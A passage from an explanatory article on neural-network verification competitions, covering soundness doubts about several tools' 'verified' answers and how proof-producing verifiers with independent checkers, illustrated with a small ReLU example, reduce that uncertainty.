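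ACT's results on dist-shift give another reason for doubt. It correctly verified the 64 instances that have no counterexample, but received penalties on seven of the eight that do. Ladner and colleagues do not report whether it reported those seven as "verified" or submitted faulty counterexamples. ACT compares its bounds with sample runs of the network, which can expose some bugs but can't detect a bound that is wrong only at unsampled inputs. The competition report doesn't establish which of ACT's extra results on the transformers are right.

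SobolBox is designed to return "verified" without a proof. It samples and optimises the network's outputs, then gives that answer if the range it found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and the tool's developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They still earned points on 204 instances, including an image-generator instance that α,β-CROWN could not decide.

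Vibecheck's developers built the tool, which came second overall, mostly with Anthropic's AI model Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 instances in the main track without a penalty. The organisers could confirm its 1,161 counterexamples by running the networks. The evidence for its 1,947 "verified" answers is that no other tool produced a valid counterexample. This is a good record, but it can't rule out a bug that affects only instances without a known counterexample. The same is true of the other tools with no penalties.

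### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier removes much of this uncertainty by recording why each case is safe. A separate, simpler program then checks the record, so a bug in the verifier's search can lead to a false result only if the checker also misses the error.

For the two-input network at ε = 1.4, the record could contain the three cases from neuron splitting:

- If both neurons are active, f = 3 − 2·x1 = 0.2 + 2(1.4 − x1).
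- If only the first is active, f = 3 − x1 − x2 = 0.2 + (1.4 − x1) + (1.4 − x2).
- If the first is inactive, the upper line for the second gives f ≥ 0.2 + ½(1.4 − x1) + ½(1.4 + x2).

Every bracket is at least 0 inside the box, so f is at least 0.2 in each case. The checker has to confirm that the algebra is correct, that the upper line is valid, and that the three cases cover the whole box. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers 2, 1 and ½.

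The verifier can find the slopes and multipliers with fast, imprecise arithmetic, since they don't have to be the best ones for a bound to be valid. The checker could then recompute the bound from them in exact fractions and reject the proof if the result is no longer positive.

The time and memory needed depend mainly on the number of cases. This example needs three, but a hard image instance can need very many, each with values for many neurons. Storing and checking them all could be slow and use a lot of memory, even though the checker doesn't repeat the search.

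Proof production also has to be built into each verifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods work only with particular tools, so they can't test the many verifiers that produce no proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "verified" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Independent checking is especially useful for work done with AI tools. Murray developed the theory of rounding errors with AI assistance and formalised it in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A reader still has to trust the definitions, the stated assumptions and Rocq itself, but does not have to trust the AI system that helped to write the proof. The certifier that ran the experiments is a separate Python program, which Rocq has not checked.

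A checker that uses exact fractions would accept a proof that ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 is positive for x between 1 and 2. To cover the deployed program, the proof would also need to bound the program's rounding errors.
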